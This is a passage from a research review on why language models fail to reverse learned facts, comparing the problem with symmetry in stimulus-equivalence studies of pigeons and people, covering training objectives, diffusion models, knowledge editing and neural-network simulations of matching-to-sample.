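| Oddity with one set, identity with the other | −1 or 1 | 1 or −1 | −1 | Antisymmetry |
| Oddity with both sets | −1 | −1 | 1 | Symmetry in four of five |

*The predictions follow from applying the matrix formula to the pigeon experiments of Frank and Wasserman, Urcuioli, and Campos and colleagues.*

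Urcuioli's theory assumes that classes with a common member merge. The formula may offer a reason why, since a similar merger in the matrix follows from a preference for simple solutions. This does not show that pigeons' brains work like a one-layer transformer, because other learning processes could produce the same pattern.

The parallel is inexact in several ways. Plain identity training helped pigeons but not Llama, which learned to copy. Llama could always repeat the name in the question, but a pigeon could not have passed its test by copying, because after a triangle it saw either red or green, and neither matches the triangle.

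The mathematics also does not explain why timing matters. Frank and Wasserman's pigeons showed weaker symmetry when identity training came late. Ma and colleagues' proof concerns the eventual result of training, which should be the same even if the identity statements are added later. Nor does the matrix explain why rats and monkeys fail after the same kind of training.

Ma and colleagues did not try oddity training, which would test the parallel directly. An experimenter could pair up the couples and train a one-layer transformer to map each wife to the wife in the paired couple, while still mapping each husband to himself. If the model works as the matrix suggests, it should name the wife in the paired couple when asked who Bob's wife is.

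## How much depends on the training objective and the architecture?

The identity experiments changed only the sentences the model learned from, not its design. Engineers can also change the architecture or the training objective, which is what the model has to predict. Most of the evidence points to the objective as the main cause of the failures, rather than to the architecture that makes ordinary language models read only from left to right. The architecture does affect how widely a model can use what it has learned.

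### Why the reverse score does not move

Suppose a tiny language model has a vocabulary of four words, A, B, C and D. It stores one score for each ordered pair, so s(B|A) is the score of B as the next word after A. It converts the scores into probabilities:

P(B|A) = exp s(B|A) / [exp s(A|A) + exp s(B|A) + exp s(C|A) + exp s(D|A)]

If every score starts at 0, each word has a 25% chance of coming next. The model now trains on the text "A B". Its error on the second word is −log P(B|A), and gradient descent with step size η changes the scores to reduce that error:

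- s(B|A) rises by η × (1 − P(B|A)).
- s(A|A), s(C|A) and s(D|A) each fall by η times that word's current probability.
- s(A|B) has no effect on the error, so it does not change.

If η is 1, the first step raises s(B|A) to 0.75 and lowers its three rivals to −0.25.

| | Before training | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B after A | 25% | 48% | 92% |
| Probability of A after B | 25% | 25% | 25% |

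*Probabilities in the four-word model, trained on "A B" with a step size of 1.*

Jeon and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind, the forward probability approaches 100% while the reverse probability stays at its starting value.

A real model also learns to predict A as the first word. That makes A more likely in general but does not connect it with B, which fits what Grosse and colleagues saw with the fictional president Zorald Pfaff. Masked training also hides A and trains the model to predict it from B. The error is then −log P(A|B), and s(A|B) rises just as s(B|A) did.

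In Kahana's single-link model of human memory, the two scores would have to be equal. Next-token prediction contains no such requirement.

### From four words to a transformer

A real model computes the score for each pair of words from weights that many words share, instead of storing each score separately, so training on one pair could change the score of another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked out when this sharing is too weak to help.

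Zhu and colleagues began with a model that represents each word as a vector and scores **y** after **x** as **x**ᵀΘ**y**, where Θ is a matrix of weights. If each vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, every ordered pair has its own entry in Θ, as in the four-word model. Random vectors with many dimensions barely overlap, so the pairs remain almost independent. They proved that the error on forward facts can then become arbitrarily small while the error on a reverse fact missing from training stays large.

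They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. The probability the model gives to the right answer approaches 100% for sentences in the training data. If the reverse of a sentence was not in the training data, the probability for that reverse never rises above 1/M, where M is the size of the vocabulary, so the model does no better than random guessing.

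The training data in this proof includes many other pairs in both directions. These pairs do not help, because each example changes the scores of its own entities but not the missing score. This may be one reason multiple-exemplar training failed with GPT-3.

The proof treats the scores as if training could adjust each one separately, starting from zero. It does not cover every transformer, since Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse new facts from thousands of examples when each entity had a single embedding. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, the model assigned the missing reverses no more probability than a random guess would.

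Zhu and colleagues extended the argument to transitivity. A one-layer model that has learned A → B and B → C from separate sentences does not learn to go directly from A to C. Such a model would therefore fail two of Sidman and Tailby's three tests for much the same reason, though Zhu and colleagues do not discuss stimulus equivalence.

Making the training rule symmetric would cause other problems. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a model that strengthened associations in both directions for every training sentence might learn "tall is John" from "John is tall".

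### Predicting words in every order

The rules of probability allow a pair to be broken down in either order:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B)

The joint probability of A and B can be written as P(A)P(B|A) or as P(B)P(A|B). The two products are equal for true probabilities, but a model trained only on the first may get the second badly wrong. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the reversal curse as one case of this wider problem. The tokens in a ten-token text can be predicted in more than 3.6 million orders, and next-token prediction trains only one of them.

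Their remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, and train the model to fill them in. Over many passes, the model has to predict each part of a text from every other part. BERT, an early masked model from Google, also learns to fill in hidden tokens, but its training hides a fixed share, usually 15%.

Kitouni and colleagues compared these objectives on pairs of code words and on real facts from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia passages, one member of each pair came first, and the researchers asked the models for either member.

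| Training objective | Code words, forward | Code words, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% | 14% | 4.3% |
| Hiding a fixed share | 21% | 22% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Hiding a varying share | 100% | 100% | 11% | 7.9% |

*Accuracy in the experiments of Kitouni and colleagues. The Wikipedia figures are for models of 100 million parameters trained from scratch.*

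The models trained with a fixed share of the text hidden did badly in both directions, so their problem was not specific to reversal. Kitouni and colleagues explain that hiding a fixed share may never hide the whole of a long name, and that a model trained to fill a few gaps may fail when it has to produce a complete answer.

Varying the share worked perfectly on the code words and less well elsewhere. On 10,000 invented biographies, the model always gave a person's birth date from the name, but gave the name from the birth date only 68% of the time. The reverse score kept rising long after the forward score reached 100%. On Wikipedia, the model was somewhat less accurate on forward questions than one trained with next-token prediction, and it still got more than 90% of reverse questions wrong.

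Larger size did not make up for the training objective. Mistral 7B, an ordinary model 70 times larger, scored 21% on forward questions after finetuning but only about 5% on reverse ones, roughly the same as before finetuning.

Kitouni and colleagues checked for over-reversal with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that treats every relation as symmetric cannot tell whether B should lead to A or C. The model trained with a varying share of tokens masked got every question right in both directions.

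They had given each objective an architecture suited to it, and the different architectures could have caused the differences in results. But they report consistent results when they ran all the objectives on the same architecture, so the objective seems to be the main cause.

### Blanks for a model that reads left to right

Masked finetuning, the method in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), trains an ordinary language model to fill in blanks without changing its architecture. The prompt contains a copy of the text with some words hidden, and the model is trained to write out the complete text.

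For Daphne Barrington, the prompt might contain "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", followed by the full sentence. The model has therefore already read the film's title in the incomplete copy when it has to predict her name. It still reads from left to right and predicts one token at a time, but it now learns to predict the director from the film.

Pan and colleagues report that this method made ordinary models resistant to the reversal curse and removed the need to reword each fact many times. It also closed the gap with diffusion language models, which are designed to fill in blanks.

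### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model trains on texts with a varying share of the words hidden, much as Kitouni and colleagues recommend. It generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each one.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. They tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, giving it one line and asking for the next or the preceding one. LLaDA got 48.8% of the next lines right and 42.4% of the preceding ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%, and the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 got 75.9% and 38.0%.

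Nie and colleagues conclude that LLaDA effectively addresses the reversal curse. The gap between its scores for recalling the next and previous lines of a poem is small, but mainly because it was much worse than Qwen at recalling the next line. It beat Qwen by only 4.4 points at recalling the previous line. The models were also trained on different texts, and nobody outside the companies knows how often each poem appeared in them.

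Jeon and colleagues made a fairer comparison by finetuning two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three ordinary models on the same facts in one direction. The facts linked parents with their children or came from T-REx, a collection of general facts.

| Facts | LLaDA | Dream | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from parent to child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
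| Trained from child to parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| General facts | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

*Accuracy on reverse questions in the experiments of Jeon and colleagues.*

The diffusion models were far better in the reverse direction, though they were often worse in the trained direction. Qwen 3.5, which Jeon and colleagues chose because it is built for reasoning, did no better than the older Qwen.

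Xue, Xie and colleagues warn in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* that comparisons like this confuse the effects of training and architecture, because diffusion models usually differ from ordinary ones in both. The Dream results partly address this problem, because Dream was made by further training Qwen 2.5, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). Dream started from Qwen's weights, yet it reversed about half of the parent-child facts and Qwen almost none. The conversion still changed both the objective and the direction of reading, so it does not show which mattered more. Pan's experiments do show this, because they changed only the objective.

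Diffusion language models have not replaced autoregressive ones. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* describes LLaDA as weaker overall than Qwen 2.5 and presents a stronger successor to LLaDA, also with eight billion parameters.

### Using a link in a new position

To explain why practice at filling the blank in "___ is B" helps with "B is ___", Jeon and colleagues analysed a one-layer diffusion model. In this model, a visible word B adds the following amount to the score of A at the blank:

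α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is how strongly the model has learned that B is evidence for A, wherever the two words appear. α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B, which depends on position. If Y(A, B) is 5 and α is 60%, B adds 3 to the score of A. If changing the order lowers α to 20%, B still adds 1.

Jeon and colleagues prove that each training step on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B). Answering the reverse question uses the same number, so the training helps there too, provided that the blank still attends to B. In an ordinary model, training on "A is B" increases Y(B, A) instead, which doesn't help with the reverse question.

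The theory predicts that how a model tracks word order matters, and Jeon and colleagues tested this with three common tracking methods. They trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then checked whether the models could predict the lowercase letter after the capital.

- Absolute position embeddings add a number for each position to the word's own vector, so B in third place looks different from B in first place. The model scored 98.3% in the trained order and 11.5% in reverse.
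- RoPE, the method in most current models, leaves the content of the word alone and rotates the vectors that determine attention. The scores were 99.3% and 43.1%.
- ALiBi changes attention only by an amount that depends on distance. The scores were 99.7% and 99.8%.

An ordinary one-layer model scored 99.8% and 0%.

These results are strong evidence that architecture affects reversal once the objective has taught the link. They also resemble Urcuioli's account of pigeons, though Jeon and colleagues do not discuss animals. In that account, pigeons treat a stimulus in a new place as a new stimulus. Absolute embeddings make a word's place part of its representation, and the model that used them had the most trouble when the place changed.

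The proof applies only to one layer, and it assumes a statistical relationship between the attention vectors that nobody has established for large models. When Jeon and colleagues finetuned LLaDA on forward facts, the probability of the right reverse answer rose steadily, as the theory predicts, but it stayed below the forward probability. The theory also does not explain how a model learns that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of".

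### Failures that remain

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that relation words are a serious problem for diffusion models. They trained LLaDA, a diffusion model, on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions of the form "A's parent is whom?". It correctly answered 92.0% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" but 46.7% of reverse questions like "Who is B's child?".

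But the model correctly answered only 24.5% of questions like "Whose child is A?", which go from A to B as the training did. So some apparent reversal failures must come from unfamiliar wording. When He and colleagues trained the model on "A is whose child?" instead, its score on "Who is B's child?" fell from 46.7% to 0.3%.

Many of LLaDA's wrong answers were garbled names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. He et al. suggest that LLaDA treats a long name as several separate pieces. At other times the model repeated the name in the question, as Llama did after plain identity training.

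LLaDA named a company's chief executive 83.7% of the time, but given the executive, it named the company less than 0.4% of the time. He et al. attribute this to unbalanced data. The question training may also have contributed in both experiments, because it hid only the answers and so trained the model only in the forward direction.

He and colleagues tried to fix these problems by hiding whole names at once, adding reversed versions of 200 pairs, and training the model to supply the inverse relation word. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the score on naming an executive's company from 0.3% to 2.9%. These gains are small, though the researchers call the method effective. The 200 reversed pairs were 13% of the parent-child pairs, and the test seems to have included them, so the model may have improved only on facts it had learned in both directions.

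### One two-way fact or two one-way facts?

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when masked training overcomes the reversal curse. They compared next-token prediction with BERT's and Pan's versions of masked training. They trained small models from scratch on Lampinen and colleagues' world of 1,000 invented entities, and finetuned BERT and Gemma 3, an ordinary model from Google, on the other benchmarks.

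In each benchmark, the training data gave many facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero on the missing direction. Models trained with masking did much better, unless the source (the entity that comes first in the forward fact) was never masked.

| Benchmark | BERT's method | Pan's method | Either method, source never hidden |
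|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

*Accuracy on reverse questions in the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues.*

BERT and Gemma differ in size, architecture and earlier training, so the lower scores for Pan's method do not show that it is worse. Hiding a fixed 15% of the tokens was enough for BERT, a large pretrained model, to reverse most of the celebrity facts, which qualifies the finding of Kitouni and colleagues.

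The last column is the most informative. These models saw every fact in full and many other facts in both directions, and BERT could also read from right to left. None of this helped when training never required a model to produce the source.

The same was true of the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a BERT-style model that always saw B and never had to predict it, the model scored 0% when asked to go from A to B. It had learned to use B only as a clue. On the invented entities, hiding the source was nearly enough for Pan's method, but BERT's method worked reliably only if training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target.

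The successful models had learned more than that A and B go together. They gave the source only when the relation made it the correct answer. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp".

To find out whether a model stores a fact once or twice, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before it answered forward and reverse questions about 20 facts. The activity for a fact differed greatly from the activity for its reverse. To test whether a fixed step separated the two, they subtracted the reverse activity from the forward activity, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

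The probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts with Pan's method, and it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source with BERT's method. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries.

This is weak evidence by itself. A linear probe can detect only simple patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated link could exist. The recordings were also made just before the model gave different answers, B in one case and A in the other, so the activity might differ even if both answers came from a single stored fact. The two measures also differ on which method groups facts more strongly by their source.

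### Changing one direction

Editing a model's weights is a more direct test. If a diffusion model stores a fact once, changing the fact in one direction should also change it in the other. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited LLaDA and Dream to give a new object for a given subject, then gave each model the new object and asked for the subject.

The edits worked in the forward direction about 95% of the time but had almost no effect in reverse, where LLaDA's score went from 22.4% to 22.5% and Dream's from 20.3% to 20.1%. When Guo and colleagues added a separate edit for the reverse direction, the reverse scores rose to 42.0% for LLaDA and 73.0% for Dream. Fitting the edits to several partly hidden versions of each statement raised them further, to 63.2% and 83.6%.

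They also measured how much of an edit each question activated. A reverse question activated only about 8% of a forward edit in LLaDA, but 56% once the reverse edit was in place. This is much stronger evidence for separate entries than the probes are, because it shows that one direction can change while the other stays the same.

Forward edits improved the models' answers to reverse questions that asked for a judgement by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. Such questions presumably name both the subject and the object, so a model could check the pair using its forward link, as it could on a multiple-choice test.

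Guo and colleagues traced how the models find a fact. The first layer moves information about the relation to the position of whichever entity is visible, and the next eight layers use this combination to look up the other entity. "Parent of" combined with Alice is therefore a different key from "child of" combined with Bob, and the model must store a separate entry for each.

This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues. The evidence their model shares between "___ is B" and "B is ___" is used to predict A from B in both cases. It is separate from the evidence used to predict B from A, just as s(A|B) is separate from s(B|A) in the four-word model.

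### Is this symmetry?

A model given masked training is more like an animal taught both directions than one that shows symmetry. Like reverse training, masked training has the model practice going from B to A on the same fact used in the test.

The model still has to generalize in one respect, because the test puts B before the blank instead of after it. A closer comparison would be a pigeon that has learned both A–B and B–A with the stimuli in fixed positions, and then sees B–A with the positions swapped. Success would show that the bird can ignore position, which pigeons often find hard, but not that it inferred B–A from A–B.

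In many of the human studies that Chartier and Fagot discounted, people saw both members of a pair at once, which gave them a similar opportunity to practise both directions. The comparison with masked training does not explain the human results in which the first picture disappeared before the second appeared, unless people kept the first picture in mind and rehearsed the pair backwards.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment with identity sentences, the model had to predict "Alice", which fits Coda-Forno's finding that the source must be a prediction target. But it predicted the name from "Alice" itself or from "Alice's husband", never from "Bob", and it still reversed about half of the marriages. So a model may not always need to practise predicting the source from its partner.

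The exception is narrow, since it depended on the wording of the identity sentences and on short names. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed even though the source was a target somewhere in training, so that condition is not enough either.

### Which claims about architecture survive?

Models that read from left to right can learn reversal. Pan's method and Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training both produced it in such models. Under ordinary training, these models lack practice at predicting A from B.

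Models that read in both directions can still fail to infer the reverse of a relation. BERT scored zero when training never hid the source, and forward edits to LLaDA and Dream did not carry over to the reverse direction. Extra layers did not help Zhu's model, and extra parameters did not help Mistral.

Two narrower claims are better supported. The comparison of three methods showed that how a model represents position affects whether it can use a link in a new word order. Wang and Sun found that how a model represents entities affects whether it can learn a general rule for reversing facts. Their models learned such a rule without training on the missing reverses, which makes them a better example of symmetry than any masked model, but neither of their methods has yet worked in a general-purpose language model.

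## How do neural networks do on the tests given to animals?

The language models described so far learned their facts from text. A few researchers have instead trained neural networks on matching-to-sample, much as psychologists train pigeons. The networks learn the trained pairs almost perfectly but usually fail the symmetry test. Some have passed, but a network can pass by learning which options to avoid, without linking B to A.

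### Matching-to-sample for small networks

Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, trained three kinds of network from scratch. One was a simple feedforward network with a single hidden layer. The others were six-layer transformers, one that processes input only from left to right, like GPT, and one that processes it in both directions, like BERT. The transformers shared an architecture with those language models but had not been trained on any text.

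The networks had to sort 24 stimuli into four classes of six, so that A1, B1, C1, D1, E1 and F1 belonged together. Each trial presented a sample and three comparisons, and the network had to give the position of the correct one. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. Five trained pairs are enough to connect a class of six, and Carrillo and colleagues arranged them in three ways:

- In a linear series, the pairs were A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F.
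- In one-to-many training, A was always the sample, as in A–B and A–C.
- In many-to-one training, A was always the correct comparison, as in B–A and C–A.

Carrillo and colleagues also varied how they chose the wrong comparisons. Experimenters usually take these from the same position in the other classes, so a trial that trains A1–B1 might offer B2 and B3 as wrong choices. In half of the conditions, Carrillo and colleagues drew them from all 18 stimuli in the other classes, as Carrillo and Betancort (2024) had done in *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*.

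Every network got at least 99% of its training trials right. The table shows the test results after training on a linear series, including results for a very simple benchmark program.

| | Reflexivity, usual | Symmetry, usual | Transitivity, usual | Reflexivity, wide | Symmetry, wide | Transitivity, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style | 9% | 56% | 30% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-style | 4% | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% | 84% |
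| Feedforward | 30% | 33% | 34% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Benchmark program | 25% | 32% | 33% | 88% | 95% | 86% |

*Correct choices in the simulations of Carrillo and colleagues, with the usual wrong comparisons or with a wide range of them.*

The wide range of wrong comparisons made a large difference. Only six of the 72 simulations reached 90% on any test, and all six had the wide range. Three of the six were runs of the benchmark program, which cannot infer a reverse relation.

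### Passing by rejection

The benchmark program keeps a table of every possible pairing of sample and comparison. It enters 1 if choosing that comparison after that sample earned a reward and 0 if it did not. Pairings it has never tried stay at about 0.5. On each trial, it picks the comparison with the highest number for that sample.

Suppose the program has learned A1–B1 and B1–C1 with the wide range of wrong comparisons. The symmetry test presents B1 and offers A1, A2 and A3. The program has never learned to choose A1 after B1, so that entry is still about 0.5. But A2 and A3 were among the wrong comparisons when it learned B1–C1, so their entries are 0. It chooses A1, which is correct, but it has learned nothing about how A1 and B1 are related and would choose a new stimulus just as readily.

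This works only if the test begins with a stimulus that was also a sample in training. In a linear series, every stimulus except F was a sample, so the program can solve four of the five reversed pairs by elimination and has to guess on the fifth. Its expected score is (4 + ⅓) / 5, or 87%. Its actual score of 95% presumably includes some lucky guesses.

After one-to-many training, the program scored 28% on the reversed trials, and the networks also did badly. These trials begin with B, C, D, E or F, none of which had ever been a sample. The networks' failure is partly due to the test, which breaks Sidman and Tailby's rule that a subject should already know each stimulus as both a sample and a comparison. But people learn equivalence classes about as well from one-to-many training as from many-to-one training, so the unfamiliar roles do not prevent them from learning.

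The results after many-to-one training show most clearly that high scores can mislead. The program scored 100% on transitivity but 23% on symmetry. After this training, inferring C from B requires going from B to A and then reversing the trained pair C–A, so a subject that could do this every time would also pass the symmetry test. The feedforward network showed the same pattern, with 93% on transitivity and 34% on symmetry, so it too must have been eliminating wrong answers.

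In another experiment, Carrillo and colleagues trained all the pairs that began with one sample, ran every test, and then moved to the next sample. The networks answered correctly whenever the test began with a stimulus that had been a sample, and failed when it began with one that had only been a comparison. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the networks probably relied on learned associations, mainly about which stimuli to reject.

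Elimination seems to explain the feedforward network's result, but not all of the BERT-style network's. On reflexivity after a linear series, elimination alone would give about 89%, because the network would have to guess when the sample was F. The BERT-style network scored 99%, so it must have got nearly all of the F trials right. Perhaps it had learned to avoid F1 after A2, and could also avoid A2 after F1. But this is only one run, and the same design scored 30% on symmetry after many-to-one training and 13% after one-to-many training.

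### Reversing an avoidance

With the usual wrong comparisons, the GPT-style network scored above chance on symmetry in all three arrangements (62% for the linear series, 82% for many-to-one and 64% for one-to-many), but only 2% to 4% on reflexivity. Random choice would have matched a stimulus to itself a third of the time, so the network was biased against that match.

Carrigan and Sidman predicted this combination in 1992 for subjects who learn what to reject. When there are two comparisons, a subject that learns to avoid B2 after A1 and can reverse this will also avoid A1 after B2, so it correctly chooses A2. But going from A1 to B2 and back leads it to avoid A1 after A1, so it fails the reflexivity test. It should also fail transitivity tests in which a single stimulus connects the sample to the correct comparison. All the transitivity tests after many-to-one and one-to-many training are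 of this kind, and the GPT-style network scored 4% and 3% on them.

Carrillo and colleagues describe the prediction but do not connect it with these scores. If the connection is right, the network reversed an avoidance it had learned. People can do this too. Johnson and Sidman found in 1993 that people tended to choose the odd stimulus on reflexivity tests when training encouraged them to reject stimuli.

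One run per condition is too few to draw a firm conclusion, because a network's random starting weights can affect what it learns. The BERT-style network scored only 4% and 3% on symmetry after the same many-to-one and one-to-many training. Both designs evidently learned strong biases that the training had not specified, and these happened to favour the wrong answer in the BERT-style network and the right answer in the other.

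Carrillo and colleagues tried to separate choosing from rejecting by using dummy stimuli. In some conditions, dummies replaced all the wrong comparisons, so a network could learn what to choose but not which members of other classes to avoid. Every network in these conditions failed the tests, which they take as a sign that learning what to reject matters. A simpler explanation is that the networks could ignore the sample during training, because a dummy was never correct and choosing the only real stimulus got every trial right.

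The opposite condition, in which the correct comparison was always a dummy, allowed the same shortcut. All three networks scored close to chance in this condition, even after a linear series with the wide range of wrong comparisons. The benchmark program, which cannot use the shortcut, scored at least 85% on each test. These conditions therefore provide little evidence about whether a network needs to learn rejection.

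Carrillo and colleagues note that some studies suggest people form equivalence classes more easily when they also learn to reject what does not belong. But a correct choice on a symmetry test looks the same whether the subject chose A1 directly or ruled out the alternatives, so Nack the beluga may have passed his test by elimination.

### Programs that pass by design

Many earlier simulations reported success, but in some the network was almost certain to pass because each stimulus had a single input unit, whether it was the sample or a comparison. Showing A1 with B1 therefore activated the same units as showing B1 with A1. The symmetry test gave the network the same input as a training trial, so it passed without inferring anything. Carrillo and colleagues avoided this by giving the sample and each comparison a separate place in the input.

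Other programs have the ability partly built in. *Equivalence Projective Simulation as a Framework for Modeling Formation of Stimulus Equivalence* (Mofrad, Yazidi and colleagues) modifies an existing learning model so that it can imitate how equivalence relations emerge. *A partially hardcoded computational model of arbitrarily applicable relational responding* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2026) combines learning from rewards with preprogrammed relational knowledge. Such models can show whether a theory is consistent, but not whether ordinary learning would produce symmetry.

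NARS, the reasoning program that researchers have used to model relational frame theory, has to learn the rule but has the means to write it down. Johansson (2025), in *Modeling Arbitrarily Applicable Relational Responding with the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, sets out how this would work. The program earns a reward for choosing Y1 after X1, and later for choosing X1 after Y1. It records both pairs and notes that each goes with the other. It then replaces the names with variables, which gives a rule for any two stimuli:

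(first, second) ⇔ (second, first)

One pair taught in both directions is enough to produce the rule. The standard transformers that Golovneva and colleagues trained did not learn to reverse new pairs from 5,000 examples.

Because NARS generalizes easily, it may generalize too far. In the version with "same" and "opposite", it also replaces the name of the relation with a variable. Under the resulting rule, any relation that holds from X to Y also holds from Y to X, which is true of sameness and opposition but false of "larger than". NARS attaches a degree of confidence to each rule and can revise it when the evidence changes, but Johansson's examples include no relation that would test whether it revises this one.

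Johansson's paper is also entirely conceptual. He worked out the steps by hand, and the existing software lacked the mechanism they require. For example, he derived that if a program learned that B1 and C1 both go with A1, and was taught to clap when it saw B1, it would also clap for C1. The paper lists this under its results, but it is a prediction about software extended with that mechanism.

Johansson and colleagues ran an extended version, in which NARS matched B with C on every trial across four blocks of 16. To do this, the program had to reverse A–B and then use A–C, but the experiment did not separately test whether it could go from B to A. The result is evidence that the mechanism works, though only for two relations and after direct practice with both kinds of inference.

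### Thousands of problems in nonsense words

Psychologists have also tested large language models trained on ordinary text. In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) adapted a test of human relational skills and gave it to two of Meta's Llama models and two of OpenAI's GPT OSS reasoning models. They wrote 1,364 problems and made ten versions of each with different nonsense words, 13,640 in all.

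A problem might contain the statements that COR is the same as WUG and WUG is the opposite of LOM, followed by the question of whether COR is the opposite of LOM. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Most problems had between one and five relevant statements, and some also had an irrelevant one. Problems with a single statement tested reversal, such as whether B is less than A when A is more than B.

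| Relations | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| More, less | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, is part of | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| I–you, here–there, now–then | 86.7% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
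| Analogies between relations | 47.3% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| Passing on a meaning | 69.0% | 82.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

*Accuracy in the experiments of Raemaekers and colleagues. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.*

In the problems in the last row, the researchers gave one nonsense word a real meaning, such as "yes", and asked what a related word meant. These problems resemble Johansson's clapping example, except that the researchers tested them on actual models.

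Reversal itself caused little trouble. On problems about sameness, difference and opposition, the Llama models got the maximum score with one statement but fell to chance as the number rose to five, while the GPT OSS models lost only about ten points. The Llama models also made more mistakes with opposites when the right answer was no, which may reflect a bias towards agreeing. Shuffling the statements made little difference overall, although the largest GPT OSS model lost about five points on several kinds of problem.

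The low scores on analogies are harder to interpret. The models were told that A is more than B and B is more than C, then asked whether A is to B as B is to C. The expected answer was yes, but the Llama models scored below 25% on such comparisons. Raemaekers and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is defensible, since A might exceed B by five and B might exceed C by twenty.

Raemaekers and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired the ability to relate arbitrary stimuli, at least as far as their test can measure it. Adults who took a shorter test of the same type scored between 80% and 90% on most relations and about 65% on analogies. But nobody has given people these particular problems, and after reviewers objected, the researchers removed a statement that the models did as well as people or better. A reviewer also pointed out that using nonsense words does not rule out earlier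 practice, because the models' training data probably contained many problems with the same structure.

Every problem included the necessary statements in the prompt, and even GPT-3 could reverse facts given there. High scores therefore do not show that a model can reverse facts it learned in training.

The same limit applies to a visual test in *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), where everything the model needed was in view and it did not have to reverse anything. The paper tests whether models that read images match them by appearance or by a shared relation. In one version, the samples were three red squares and three blue triangles. The model chose between three green circles, which match the samples in number, and five red squares, which look like the first sample. In each of three model families, the larger model matched by number more often than the smaller one, by 30 to 73 percentage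 points.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a pretrained language model on arbitrary pairs by matching-to-sample and then tested it for symmetry. Carrillo's transformers learned pairs through changes to their weights but had no earlier training on text, while Raemaekers's language models were given the pairs in their prompts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, but they used sentences and mostly asked it to produce the answer.

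It is therefore unknown how a language model would do on the task that monkeys and baboons failed. The reversal curse does not settle the question, because matching-to-sample shows the subject the possible answers, and a forward link might then be enough to choose correctly.

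## How should reversal be tested in language models?

An animal can fail a symmetry test because a familiar picture appears in an unfamiliar place, or pass because it accidentally learned the answer during training. Language models can fail and pass for similar reasons, but they are easier to test well than pigeons. An experimenter can control every word of the finetuning data, train the same model many times, and measure the probability of answers the model would never give.

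### Fair training and fair questions

The reverse of a test fact must not appear anywhere in training, because a right answer would then show only that the model had learned the reverse directly. Invented facts mostly prevent this, since no web page states them in either order, but the finetuning text can still contain the reverse by accident. For example, if a document names Daphne Barrington, then her film, and then Barrington again, the model has to predict her name after reading the title. The five-month-olds who heard a word, saw a picture and then heard the same word again encountered the reverse order in much the same way.

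This leak is probably small for a language model, which can copy the name from the earlier sentence without learning anything about the film. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated full names in this way, and their models still could not reverse the facts. But experimenters can easily avoid the leak by making each training document one short sentence, as Berglund and colleagues did. Many finetuning programs join short documents into longer sequences to save computation, so experimenters should also check that two versions of a fact never share a sequence.

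If a model learns by filling in blanks, its training must also never hide the name while showing the description. Reverses of other facts can stay in the data if the aim is to test whether the model learns a general rule from examples. Coda-Forno and colleagues, for example, withheld only the reverses of the test facts.

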